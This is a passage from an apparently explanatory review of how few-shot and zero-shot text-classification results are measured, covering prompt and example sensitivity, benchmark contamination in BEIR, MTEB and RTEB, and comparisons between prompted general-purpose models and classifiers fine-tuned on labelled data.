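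They then measured how well a true few-shot user can choose a prompt. Their main test was LAMA, in which a model completes statements of fact such as "The birthplace of Dante was". It covers 41 kinds of fact, with about 12 wordings for each. They gave five examples to each of nine models, which ranged from 82 million to 175 billion weights, and chose a wording by leave-one-out cross-validation. This method hides each example in turn, shows the model the other four and measures how much probability it gives the right answer. They averaged over all 120 orders of the five examples. They also tried a related criterion, minimum description length, which scores each example after showing the model only the earlier ones.

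The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt on average, closing only 20% to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best. For the largest model, GPT-3 with 175 billion weights, cross-validation picked the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing. For most model sizes, the chosen prompt beat the average one only about 56% of the time. Neither having up to 40 examples nor using more computation clearly helped.

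The figure of 5 to 7 points may be slightly too high. Perez and colleagues seem to have picked the best prompt by the same test accuracy they report for it, so a prompt could come out best partly by luck. With 120 test questions per kind of fact, chance alone can move a prompt's accuracy by four or five points. But they found the same pattern when they chose among three or four prompts for other tasks, and when they chose training settings.

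One study tested 16 combinations of two training settings for ADAPET, a method that fine-tunes a pretrained model on 32 examples. Averaged over eight tasks, the best combination scored 77.2, a random one 73.9 and the one picked by cross-validation 73.0. ADAPET's published score of 77.3 had relied on validation data. Without such data, it scored below PET, an older method that scored 74.1, though PET's developers probably used some validation data as well.

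The reason is mostly noise in small samples. If a prompt's true success rate is p, the accuracy measured on n examples has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.5 and n = 10, this is √0.025 = 0.158, or about 16 points. If two prompts with true success rates of 50% and 60% are each tested on a separate set of ten examples, the worse prompt scores higher 25% of the time and ties 16% of the time. Reducing the standard deviation to 5 points takes 100 examples, and reducing it to 1.6 points takes 1,000.

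Tuned few-shot learning is still normal practice. *Hyperband-based Bayesian Optimization for Black-box Prompt Selection* (Schneider, Wistuba and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that finds a good combination of instruction and examples with fewer model calls, but it still scores candidates on a labelled validation set. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new model, states that its developers chose the worked examples for standard reasoning tests because they gave strong results across several models. Scores obtained this way are closer to what a model can do with good examples than to what it does with typical ones.

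### How much scores vary

In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the choice of examples from the effect of their order. For each of 15 models and each dataset, they drew ten sets of examples and put each set in ten random orders. The classification prompts had two examples per category. The average standard deviation was 2.25 points when they changed the examples and kept the order fixed, and 1.97 when they reordered the same examples.

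This much variation can distort comparisons. Scores from two randomly drawn sets of examples would typically differ by about three points, as much as many new methods gain over old ones. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of ten random orders would differ by about six points. Earlier models were probably more sensitive, since Li and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which reordering the examples alone changed GPT-3's accuracy by tens of points. The newest model they tested, GPT-5 nano, was still more sensitive to order (2.3 points) than most of the small open models. They didn't test full-size commercial models.

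Users can search for a good order of examples by testing several on labelled data. In classification tasks, testing 16 to 32 orders reached at least 98% of the best order's accuracy, but the search needed around 250 labelled examples to work reliably. The order that worked best on one set of maths problems was no better than average on another, so this search is a form of tuning that has to be repeated for each new domain.

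Models are also sensitive to meaningless details of prompt format. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews tests in which changing only the separators, capital letters or spacing affected results. Evidence is mixed on whether larger models are more stable. The same review cites a study of Llama 2 in which the standard deviation across prompts rose slightly, from 0.133 to 0.156, between the 7-billion and 70-billion versions, although average scores improved. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), however, reports that sensitivity falls steadily with size within each model family. It also reports a large drop in sensitivity between no examples and one. One example may show the model what the question and answer should look like, so that the wording has less effect.

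The results of fine-tuning on a few examples also depend on the random seed, which sets, for example, the order in which the model sees them. Köksal, Schick and Schütze (2022), in *MEAL*, fine-tuned ALBERT, a relative of BERT, on 32 examples, using five training sets and 20 seeds for each. On RTE, a two-way inference task, accuracy differed by up to 23.5 points between seeds with the same training set, and by up to 13.7 between training sets. Two runs reached accuracies of 58.5% and 71.5% even though both models fitted their training examples almost perfectly, so the better model could not be identified from training. Combining the predictions of five runs cut the average standard deviation from 2.28 to 1.12 and raised accuracy by a point.

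Even a fixed prompt doesn't always give the same result. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cites a study by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs under settings meant to make the output deterministic.

### When more examples lower the score

In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) asked five models to sort 200 news articles into four topics, with up to eight examples in the prompt. The table shows macro F1.

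| Model | No examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.6 | 89.6 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 89.8 | 91.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.5 | 82.5 | 87.5 | 87.1 | 89.1 | 89.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 84.2 | 83.5 | 55.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.7 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 70.4 | 74.6 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.7 | 75.7 | 63.5 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 78.1 |

The best number of examples varies by model, and two of the five did best with none. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest score without examples and lost 27 points when given two. A likely reason is that two examples can show at most two of the four topics, which may lead a model to favour those. Dwivedi and Soni used only one set of examples for each count, so the drop could also be peculiar to the two examples they chose. With 200 articles, a score near 90 has a margin of error of about four points either way, and the gains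 of the first two models are within or close to that margin.

Part of the original drop came from the scoring program. It searched the answer for an exact category name and often failed when Llama 3.3 70B added an explanation or wrote the name differently. Correcting the program raised that model's scores by up to 206%. The table has the corrected figures.

*How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion weights on language inference. It used ten random sets of examples for each setting, which makes its results more reliable. On MultiNLI, Gemma 2 performed steadily at every number of examples. Phi-4-mini gave nearly every pair the same label with up to five examples, so a study that stopped there would have ranked it last, but with 15 it reached 80.7% accuracy, almost the same as Gemma 2's best. On QNLI, which pairs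 questions with sentences that may answer them, adding examples lowered Llama 3.1's score, except that a single example labelled "entailment" raised it.

The label of a single example can skew a model's predictions overall. Dikaios and colleagues measured the share of predictions that would have to change category to match the true balance of labels. For Llama 3.2 on MultiNLI, this share was 26% without examples, 28% after one "entailment" example and 61% after one "neutral" example. With three equally common labels, the maximum is 67%, which occurs when every prediction is the same. Mistral 7B was the exception, as the example's label had no significant effect on any dataset.

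Longer lists of examples can also hurt performance. In *The Few-shot Dilemma* (2025), Tang, Tuncel and colleagues classified software requirements with up to 160 examples, choosing the ones that shared the most distinctive words with each test item. On the larger of their two datasets, GPT-4o and three other models did best with about 5 to 20 examples and then declined slowly, while DeepSeek-V3 levelled off and Mistral 7B kept improving. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) reports a more extreme case on MultiNLI, where Qwen2.5-7B ranked first among the tested models with 4 examples and last with 128.

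Stronger models seem to gain less from examples and to be hurt less by them. In *TextReasoningBench*, Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026) tested models on five classification datasets, with no examples and with four. Examples improved GPT-5's accuracy on every dataset, by 0.6 to 3.6 points. Their effect on Qwen3-8B ranged from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 13.6, with the largest gains on irony and sarcasm, where examples may show what the annotators counted as sarcastic. Size alone doesn't explain the difference. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) found that Llama models with up to 70 billion weights mostly did no better with three examples than with none. On maths problems, *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that worked examples rarely helped recent strong models and mainly taught them the output format.

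GPT-5 is no longer current, and none of these studies varied the examples for a full-size frontier model, so the evidence that such models are still sensitive to the choice of examples is indirect. Small gains from examples suggest that the choice matters less. A model that gains 1 point from four examples probably won't lose 20 points from a bad set, although the Llama 3.3 70B results are a reason not to assume this.

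### Choosing examples for each test item

Many systems search a pool of labelled texts for the examples most similar to each test item instead of choosing them at random. This helps most when the prompt contains few examples. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), on detecting illicit advertising, random examples gave unstable results when the prompt contained eight or fewer, and retrieved examples did consistently better. The choice matters less with hundreds of examples. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) found that more careful selection gave little or no gain over random selection, but *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) still got consistent gains with Gemini models from simple selection rules.

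Retrieving examples requires a pool of labelled data, which is seldom counted in k, the number of examples in the prompt. On BANKING77, *Meta-Sel* (2026) reports that five language models averaged 53.6% accuracy with random examples and 86.3% with examples picked by a program trained on labelled data. The prompts were few-shot, but the improvement came from the labelled queries used to select the examples. For comparison, Casanueva and colleagues' best small classifier reached 85.2% with a total of 770 labelled queries.

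### What a few-shot result should report

A score from one set of examples is weak evidence of the score another set would give. Suppose a system scores 71, 78, 74, 80 and 72 with five random sets. A researcher who had drawn only the fourth set would have reported 80. The mean is 75 and the standard deviation 3.9, so the standard error of the mean is 3.9/√5 = 1.7. With five samples, a 95% confidence interval for the mean extends 2.78 standard errors either way, from about 70 to 80.

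Intervals can measure different kinds of variation. Dikaios and colleagues computed their interval across ten sets of examples, so it shows how much the score varies with the choice of examples. Dwivedi and Soni resampled the test articles and kept the examples fixed, so their intervals don't show how much the score would change with another set of examples. A comparison of two systems is more sensitive if both get the same sets in the same orders, because the choice and order of examples then affect both.

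Perez and colleagues recommend reporting every prompt and setting tried, and including validation examples in the total number of examples used. Ideally, researchers should run the test once, after all decisions are final. Perez and colleagues also warn against copying settings that an earlier paper tuned on the same benchmark, since those settings depend on the benchmark's labels.

Such rules are hard to enforce, and Perez and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may have to release only a few labelled examples and keep the test labels private. RAFT, a benchmark from later in 2021, does this for eleven text-classification tasks taken from real uses, with 50 labelled examples for each. One of the tasks is BANKING77, where 50 examples can't cover all 77 intents. FLEX, also from 2021, standardises how researchers sample episodes. Its designers also worked out how to divide a fixed amount of computing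 between episodes and test items to get narrow confidence intervals. Private labels don't stop a team from submitting many versions and keeping the best, so teams should also report how many they submitted.

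## When the test data have already been seen

Whether a domain is unseen depends on what a system has trained on, so a test can stop being new without changing. Contamination in the narrow sense means that a model's training data contain test items or near copies of them. The wider sense also includes labelled data from the same source and developers' choices based on test scores. Both kinds of contamination can distort a score more than the category and slot names that training and test data often share, because the texts or answers themselves may be familiar.

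### How an unseen domain becomes familiar

Exposure is hardest to trace when it happens in pretraining. Developers of large models collect text from much of the public web, and most test datasets consist of public text, so a model may have trained on IMDb's film reviews before anyone tests it on them. If it saw only the text, it became somewhat familiar with the vocabulary and subject matter. That familiarity would also help a company whose text is similar and public, but not a hospital with private notes, so the score overstates what the hospital can expect. If the answers appeared beside the text, as star ratings do beside reviews, the model may simply recall some of them.

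Developers can introduce labelled examples during instruction tuning, when they train a pretrained model further on many tasks written as instructions with correct answers. They often take these tasks from the training portions of public datasets. The model does not train on the test items, but it learns the dataset's style, categories and annotators' habits, so a "zero-shot" score on that dataset measures performance in a domain the model has already seen.

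Suppose a system scores 85 on its training sources and 60 on a new one. Training on labelled examples from the new source might raise the score from 60 to 80 and shrink the measured gap from 25 points to 5, but the gap on the next new source could still be 25 points. For example, the entity recogniser InstructUIE led on the MIT datasets it had trained on and came last on CrossNER.

Developers can also overfit to a test without training on any of it. Suppose they try 20 equally good versions of a model, and chance moves each version's score independently, with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of the 20 will score about 1.9 points above the true level, and the best of 100 about 2.5. This surplus disappears on a new dataset. A public leaderboard also shows developers where their model is weak, and they can add training data for those domains.

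### BEIR and the systems trained on it

Contamination is best documented in text retrieval, the task of ranking documents by how well they match a query. The traditional method, BM25, needs no training. It scores a document by the query words it contains, giving more weight to rarer words and less to each repetition, and adjusts for the document's length. A dense retriever learns embeddings from pairs of queries and relevant documents, then ranks documents by how close their embeddings are to the query's.

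In 2021 Nandan Thakur and colleagues released BEIR, a collection of 18 datasets for testing retrieval systems on domains they had not trained on. It covers five kinds of retrieval system under the same conditions (Tateno, 2026, *HAKARI-Bench*). According to *DRAMA* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2025), BEIR's design encouraged researchers to fine-tune only on MS MARCO, a large set of questions from Bing search logs with matching passages. For systems fine-tuned this way, BEIR's biomedical, financial and scientific datasets were unseen domains.

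The usual score, nDCG@10, depends only on the top ten results. A relevant document at position i adds 1/log₂(i + 1) to a total. The score is this total divided by the best possible total, so it lies between 0 and 1. If only one document is relevant, the score is 1 if it is ranked first, 0.63 if second and 0.29 if tenth.

Dense retrievers did well on the kind of data they had trained on but often lost to BM25 on other data, probably because of rare terms. If a query names an unusual drug, BM25 finds the documents that contain the name, while a dense retriever trained on web searches may place the name close to other drugs. However, BM25's advantage may partly reflect how BEIR's designers built the tests. In several datasets the document marked relevant is a written answer to the query, and such answers tend to repeat the question's words, as Killingback and Zamani (2025) point out in *Benchmarking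 Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks*.

Researchers soon began training on data beyond MS MARCO. Ma and colleagues write that many recent retrievers train on labelled data from BEIR's own evaluation tasks. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, concludes that BEIR is no longer a true zero-shot benchmark because this practice has become routine. Ma and colleagues trained their own models on MS MARCO, questions about Wikipedia and fact-checking data, but left out specialist tasks such as financial questions and scientific papers. BEIR also contains Wikipedia questions and fact-checking, so only its specialist datasets remained unseen.

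Sun, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *ZEROGR*, combined the training portions of public retrieval datasets into an instruction-tuning set with 69 tasks and about 41 million query-document pairs. Because some of these tasks also belong to MAIR, one of their two test collections, they divided MAIR into seen and unseen tasks. Scores on unseen tasks rose as they added training tasks. The split is a sensible way to handle the overlap, but the unseen tasks do not come from unseen domains, since all six areas the test tasks cover (academic, code, finance, legal, medical and web search) also supplied training data.

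### Counting the datasets a model trained on

Many of BEIR's datasets are also part of MTEB, the embedding benchmark. Its maintainers tried to make training on the benchmark visible with a "zero-shot score", which Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025) describe in *Maintaining MTEB*:

z = 1 − n_train / n_total

Here n_total is the number of datasets in the benchmark and n_train is the number the model trained on. A model that trained on 2 of 40 datasets scores 95%, as does E5-Mistral, one of the embedding models in BTZSC. Chung and colleagues report that the highest-ranked models on the older English leaderboard got their scores by training on benchmark tasks, and that lower-ranked models may generalise better.

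At first, the leaderboard's default list included only models with a zero-shot score of 100% or with unknown training data. Developers who disclosed training on even one benchmark dataset therefore had their models left out, while models with undisclosed training data were still listed. After users objected that this penalised honesty, the maintainers replaced the filter with more detailed options.

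The score also depends on what developers choose to disclose. A dataset counts the same whether it supplied a hundred examples or a million, and the score leaves out pretraining text and datasets that closely resemble the benchmark's own.

### RTEB's private test sets

In October 2025 the maintainers launched RTEB, the Retrieval Embedding Benchmark, with 20 open datasets and 13 closed ones, mostly in law, finance, healthcare and code, according to Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB* (2025). Anyone can download the open sets. The maintainers run the tests on the closed sets themselves and publish only descriptions, statistics and a few sample items. They interpret a large drop in scores from the open to the closed sets as a sign of overfitting, and report such a drop for some models.

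The embedding developer Octen published a copy of the leaderboard as it stood on 12 January 2026, with both averages for 18 models. All 18 scored higher on the private sets, by 2 to 20 points and by 10.4 on average (a point is 0.01 of nDCG@10). The private sets are evidently easier overall, so readers can learn little about any one model from the raw difference between its two scores.

A fairer comparison measures how far each model's private score is from a fitted line, as with the fine-tuned models in GLUE-X. The least-squares line through the 18 models is expected private score = 0.745 + 0.54 × (public score − 0.641). The table shows six of the models.

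| Model | Public sets | Private sets | Difference | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.795 | 0.816 | +0.020 | −0.013 |
| voyage-3-large | 0.743 | 0.828 | +0.084 | +0.027 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.731 | 0.784 | +0.053 | −0.010 |
| Cohere-embed-v4.0 | 0.653 | 0.794 | +0.141 | +0.042 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 0.581 | 0.669 | +0.089 | −0.043 |
| E5-Mistral | 0.509 | 0.709 | +0.200 | +0.036 |

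Octen's model is close to normal when judged by distance from the line, though it looks the most overfitted of the six by raw difference. NV-Embed-v2 falls furthest below the line. Octen made its model by fine-tuning Qwen3-Embedding-8B on machine-generated data for RTEB's four domains and all its languages. This raised the public score by 6.4 points and the private score by 3.2, close to the 3.5 the line predicts. About half the public gain carried over to the private sets, which is typical for this benchmark. However, distance from the line can't reveal exposure that all the models share.

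Language is another possible explanation for the differences. At launch, seven of the 13 closed sets were wholly or partly in German, French or Japanese, while only four of the 20 open sets included languages other than English. A reader commented under the announcement that English-only models did worse on the closed sets, which would happen even without overfitting.

Some of the text in the closed sets was already public. One set draws on TAT-QA, a public set of questions about financial reports, and another on FiQA, which is also in BEIR. Others come from a French court's published decisions, a Japanese government website and public code on GitHub. These texts may therefore be in many models' pretraining data, and the main things the maintainers keep secret are which texts they chose and how they paired them with queries.

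Octen then complained that some participants had access to the private sets, and pointed to models whose lead came mostly from those sets. Octen had an interest in the dispute, since its own table ranks its best model first on the public sets and second on the private ones. MTEB responded by removing the private average from the leaderboard and ranking models on the public sets alone. On 30 November 2026, the page for MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual* leaderboard still described the removal as temporary.

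RTEB's designers treat a weak score on private data as a sign of overfitting to public data, while Octen treated a strong score as a sign of access to the private data. The difference between the public and private averages can't show which explanation is right. It would be easier to interpret if each private set were paired with a public set from the same domain, as in the "rugged score" that *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) proposes, although the paired sets would still have to be equally hard.

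### Looking for copies in the training data

The standard check for contamination looks for n-grams, or runs of consecutive words, that occur in both the training data and a test item. Developers might search for shared runs of 13 words, for example, and remove the matches from the training data. This works well for copied paragraphs but badly for short texts. A typical request to a voice assistant has fewer than 13 words, and a much shorter run such as "what's the weather in" would match thousands of harmless pages.

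Rewriting also defeats the check. "My card was declined at the supermarket this morning" and "The shop's terminal rejected my bank card earlier today" don't share two consecutive words, yet a banking assistant would assign both the same intent. A model trained on one, with its label, has a large advantage on the other. Roig cites an experiment in which a model with 13 billion weights, trained on rewritten test items, matched the scores of GPT-4, a far stronger model at the time. Bommarito (2026), in *SHELF*, a benchmark of library cataloguing tasks, cites the same work to show that n-gram checks miss such a model. The rewriting can also be unintentional, because developers now use language models to generate much of their training data, and a model that has memorized a benchmark can reproduce versions of its items.

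Only someone with the training data can run an n-gram search. Others can hide one wrong option in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to fill it in. A model can work out the right answer from knowledge of the subject, but there are many possible wrong options, so an exact match suggests that the model has seen the question. Roig cites exact matches on 52% to 57% of items in contaminated parts of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. The method doesn't suit sentiment or intent classification, where every item has the same options.

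### Writing new test data

Researchers can avoid copies altogether by testing on text that did not exist when the model was trained. Bommarito had 25 language models write 62,899 documents, each with a specified subject, genre and audience. The documents date from November 2025 or later, after the release of every embedding model in the study. Once they are published, later models can train on them, but Bommarito's software can generate a new set with the same categories.

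Synthetic tests are less realistic. When Bommarito compared the subject tasks with human-written books and real catalogue records, the models ranked similarly but their scores did not carry over. A library can therefore use a synthetic test to choose between models, but not to estimate how accurate the chosen one will be on its own catalogue. Bommarito also cites evidence that neural retrievers favour machine-written text over equivalent human text, and that machine-written versions of two reading-comprehension datasets were easier for models than the originals. Models may thus score higher on a synthetic set because of how the text is written, and a lower score on a human-written set may not be a sign of contamination.

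Synthetic datasets can also leak between their own training and test data. In a pilot by Bommarito, eight models wrote documents from each of 600 specifications. When the documents were split at random, 598 of the specifications had documents in both the training and test data. The newer part of the collection keeps all documents from a specification in the same split, but the 42,532 older documents, about two thirds of the total, are still split individually.

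Roig's software generates test documents without a language model. It first fills a database with invented facts, such as the parties, dates and rents in a set of leases, and then produces documents from templates. It can create a new collection at any time, and every question has a known answer. The templates limit the variety of the documents, and Roig claims only that a system that fails on these documents will also fail on real ones, not that a system that passes will succeed on real ones.

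New test data written by people avoid the problem of machine-generated style, but annotation is expensive, and the data stop being new once someone publishes them or trains on them. A stated training cutoff is also only the developer's claim, and developers sometimes update a model after its first release.

Private test sets stay useful for longer, but outsiders can't check the labels, look for errors that favour one kind of system or find out why their own model failed. They may not be able to use the sets at all. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) reports RTEB scores on the 16 open datasets only. The sets aren't completely secret either, because testing a model that runs on its developer's computers means sending the private texts there. RTEB's maintainers have promised not to publish models trained on the private sets, but that promise doesn't bind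 the companies whose models they test.

### How much exposure raises scores

Direct measurements for language-understanding tasks are scarce, and the results range from almost no effect to very large ones. In 2020, Brown and colleagues searched for 13-word overlaps between GPT-3's pretraining text and the benchmarks used to test it. They flagged more than half of the items in a quarter of the benchmarks, but accuracy hardly changed on most benchmarks when they removed the flagged items. Many of these items were reading passages that also appear on the web without the questions and answers. Seeing the passages alone seems to have helped GPT-3 little, although any overlaps the search missed would have remained in both the full and the reduced test sets.

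A different approach is to rewrite the test. Frank and Afli (2026), in *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, used a language model to paraphrase, summarise, expand or translate the inputs of 19 English datasets at test time. The average score of 11 embedding models fell by 8.4 points, or by 4.6 when translations were excluded. Human raters gave the rewritten texts an average of 4.1 out of 5 for quality, so poor rewriting probably doesn't explain most of the drop.

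Frank and Afli present the drop as a measure of robustness, and it is only indirect evidence of contamination. A model that has memorised exact wording would lose points, but so would one that is sensitive to style. A model that has learned the answers may also still recognise a paraphrase. On 13 multilingual datasets the loss was only about 2 points. Heavier exposure to popular English datasets could explain the smaller loss, but so could differences in the tasks and models.

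NV-Embed-v2 ranked first on the original English datasets but fell to fourth after they were rewritten. It also fell furthest below the line on RTEB's private sets in the table above. Both tests use new material and indicate that its public scores overstate its ability, but neither can show whether exposure to the test data is the cause.

New tests built to match old ones give a more direct measure. Bommarito notes that some models' accuracy was up to eight points lower on GSM1k, a new set of school mathematics problems, than on the popular set it was modelled on. In mathematics, recalling an answer saves a chain of reasoning steps, so the result may not hold for sorting reviews.

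The tool-use benchmark *MCP-Atlas* (2026) divides its 1,000 tasks into a public and a private half. Models' pass rates ranged from 0.8 points higher on the private half to 9.6 points higher on the public one. The differences cluster by developer, averaging 8.4 points for OpenAI's models, 5.2 for Google's, 4.8 for Anthropic's and 3.8 for open models. *MCP-Atlas* treats this as a reason to investigate, not as evidence of memorisation. That is sensible, because at a pass rate of 50% the difference between two sets of 500 tasks has a standard error of about 3.2 points, and the public tasks may be somewhat easier for all models. An easier public half would not by itself explain why some developers' models gain more than others', but there are few models, and their developers may have trained them for different kinds of task.

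*Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (Bodner, 2026) found that leakage had little effect on a different kind of result, the change in performance when a classification request is altered. The study tested eight changes, such as adding labelled examples similar to the input, on eight commercial and open models that choose from a list of options. It used public datasets, including CLINC150, and four private synthetic ones. A planned test for distortion flagged two of the eight changes, but none of the clear effects reversed direction on average. Wrong labels among the examples hurt every model on both public and private data. Adding similar examples helped four of six models on public items and three of the six on private ones.

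Bodner compared gains and losses rather than raw accuracy. If exposure adds five points to a model's score both with and without examples in the prompt, the gain from the examples stays the same. Public datasets may therefore remain usable for comparing two ways of prompting one model, even when they no longer reliably estimate its accuracy on new text. Comparisons between models are less safe, because exposure differs between models.

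### What "unseen" can mean when the training data are secret

Outsiders can't list the domains that most large commercial models have seen, so they can't calculate a transfer gap in the usual way. They can still have evidence that particular test items are unseen. An item written last week can't be in the training data of a model released last month, and documents that have never left a company are unlikely to be. But unseen items can come from a domain the model has seen. A model tested on one bank's newest customer messages has almost certainly trained on other people's complaints about declined cards, and perhaps on BANKING77 with its labels.

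When a paper applies "zero-shot" to such a model, the term therefore describes only the prompt, unless the researchers explain how they know the test is new. It helps to report the date of the test items, the model's release date, who has had access to the items, and whether the text or labels came from public datasets. Other researchers can examine a claim that the test was "written after the model's release and never published", but they usually can't examine a claim that it covers an "unseen domain".

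For a bank deciding whether to use a model, it matters little whether the domain was unseen, because anything the model learned about bank customers in pretraining will help with next year's customers too. Memorized test answers, however, can inflate the model's score without making it any better at handling new messages. The bank can avoid this problem by testing the model on a few hundred of its own recent messages, labelled by its staff and kept off the web.

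## General-purpose models against models trained for the domain

A bank that has labelled a few hundred of its own messages to test a prompted model could label more and train a small classifier on them. It could also use a classifier trained on another domain, but even an old prompted model beat such classifiers on most of BOSS's unseen sources. The harder choice is between a prompted general-purpose model and a model trained on labelled data from the bank's own domain.

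### What a fair comparison counts

Both systems have to answer the same test items, although some published comparisons borrow one of the two scores from an earlier paper. The label count should also include examples used to choose a prompt or stop training. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, first selected their classifiers on a full development set, so a financial-sentiment classifier "trained on 100 labels" had drawn on 875. In a second run they trained on 80 labels and selected on the other 20, and its macro F1 fell from 64.3 to 51.0. (They also changed the training schedule, which may explain part of the drop.)

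A poor setup can also lower the prompted model's score. In the same study, Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, scored 63.5 on financial sentiment with one prompt format and 73.1 with another. A version that Together AI had trained further for such decisions scored 10 points higher than the original with the first format, but had no advantage with the second.

The comparison should include cost and speed. A classifier trained for the domain needs labels and training first but is then very cheap to run, while a prompted general-purpose model needs neither but takes money and time for every text.

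Much of the evidence from late 2026 concerns typed decision models, which take a text, a question and a list of options, and return a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. Like a chat model given an instruction, they can work on a new domain without labelled examples. One is Jev, a commercial model that TypeSafe released in September 2026.

### How many labels a prompt is worth

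A learning curve plots a system's score against the number of labelled examples it trained on. A model prompted without examples uses no labels, so its score is a horizontal line on the same chart. The crossover point is the number of labels at which the curve rises above the line. Le Scao and Rush used this idea in 2021 to express the value of a prompt in labelled examples.

Suppose a prompted model scores 82, and a classifier scores 60 with 100 labels, 74 with 250, 81 with 500 and 86 with 1,000. The classifier overtakes the prompted model somewhere between 500 and 1,000 labels. A straight line between those two points reaches 82 at 500 + 500 × (82 − 81)/(86 − 81) = 600 labels. This is a rough estimate, because a different 500 examples would have given a different score.

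Iqbal and colleagues trained five classifiers at each budget, on different subsets, and resampled both the classifiers and the test items to get a 95% interval for the difference from Jev. They place the crossover at the first budget where the whole interval is above zero. This rule is cautious, especially with small test sets. On question types, the average curve passes Jev at about 765 labels, but with only 500 test questions, the interval is not entirely above zero until the budget of 2,500 labels.

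The table gives their results in macro F1. DeBERTa-v3-large is a pretrained network in the BERT family. The last column is for Qwen3.5-4B with an adapter trained on the task, which they tried only at 100, 500 and 2,500 labels.

| Dataset | Categories | Jev, no labels | DeBERTa, all labels | Labels for DeBERTa to pass Jev | Labels for adapted Qwen to pass Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 3 | 51.4 | 70.3 | 100–250 | 100 or fewer |
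| FPB (financial sentiment) | 3 | 75.2 | 87.0 | 250–500 | 100 or fewer |
| TREC-6 (question types) | 6 | 92.2 | 97.1 | 1,000–2,500 | 500–2,500 |
| HWU64 (home-assistant intents) | 64 | 90.8 | 93.9 | 2,500–5,000 | 500–2,500 |
| CLINC150 (assistant intents) | 150 | 97.8 | 98.0 | not clearly, even with 14,939 | 500–2,500, barely |

A low crossover point doesn't mean that the trained classifier is good, because Jev can be easy to pass: it scores only 51.4 on hate speech. The crossover rises with the number of categories, partly because the same budget gives fewer examples of each, but Jev also leaves less room for improvement on the intent datasets. Five datasets are too few to separate the two causes.

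The adapted Qwen model needs fewer labels because it can already match a request to a written option. With 100 labels it was 2.6 points behind Jev on CLINC150, while DeBERTa, which had seen no examples of 50 of the 150 intents, was 76.3 points behind. But the adapted model's narrow win on CLINC150 disappeared once the labels for model selection were taken from the same budget.

The intent scores also overstate every system's accuracy, because Iqbal and colleagues offered only the 18 to 22 intents in the correct group, which always included the right answer. When a simple program had to pick the group first, it chose the wrong one for 6.2% of CLINC150 requests and 7.0% of HWU64 requests, and every system lost 5 to 6 points of accuracy.

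*OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) compares two models on finding personal data in text, a task close to entity recognition. One is OpenAI's model of that name, used without further training, and the other is a fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT. The fine-tuned model needed about 500 training examples to overtake the filter on synthetic English text and about 1,000 on synthetic medical text. In French, German and Spanish, 100 were enough, and in German the fine-tuned model then reached an F1 of 0.828, against the filter's 0.601. These results are for marking personal data without naming its type. The fine-tuned model did worse with small training sets when it had to distinguish 17 types, where 100 examples leave about six for each.

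Fine-tuning on a very small training set can also match an older prompted model. Vajjala and Shimangaud (2025), in *Text Classification in the LLM Era*, fine-tuned on ten examples per category. This beat GPT-4 without examples by more than 5% on two tasks, gave similar results on intents and did not help on sentiment. Tasks with more categories had more training data, which may explain part of the pattern.

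### Which tasks reward training

In *Do BERT-Like Bidirectional Models Still Perform Better on Text Classification* (Findings of EMNLP 2025), Zhang, Huang and colleagues compared three approaches on six two-way classification tasks. These included fine-tuning four BERT-like encoders, each with 100 to 125 million weights, and prompting two language models, Qwen2.5 (7 billion weights) for Chinese text and Llama 3 (8 billion) for English.

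The third approach runs the text through one of these language models and takes the activations (the numbers the network computes) about three quarters of the way through the layers. It trains a small classifier on them instead of using the model's answer, and leaves the language model's weights fixed. SAPLMA uses a small neural network as the classifier. MM-Probe averages the activations of the positive training examples and those of the negative ones, then scores new texts along the direction between the two averages. Both need labels, like the fine-tuned encoders.

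The table shows F1. The second column gives the best of the four encoders, and the third gives SAPLMA, which matched or beat MM-Probe everywhere.

| Task | Best fine-tuned encoder | Classifier on internal activations | Prompted model, 7–8 billion weights | Prompted GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese hate speech | 89.4 | 82.1 | 65.9 | 79.6 |
| The same, with emoji substitutions | 84.9 | 78.5 | 61.5 | 75.4 |
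| The same, with homophones | 84.7 | 76.4 | 59.3 | 74.1 |
| Legal text in source code | 96.0 | 92.4 | 81.7 | not tested |
| Malicious code | 99.7 | 99.7 | 96.3 | not tested |
| False statements | 75.8 | 90.0 | 86.2 | not tested |

Fine-tuned encoders beat the activation classifier on hate speech by 6 to 8 points. Writers who disguise insults with emoji or similar-sounding characters do so in regular ways that a model can learn from examples. On the last task, even the prompted Llama 3, with no labels, beat the best encoder by 10 points. Rejecting "Beijing is a city in Palau" requires knowing where Beijing is, and no training set of this size covers enough facts.

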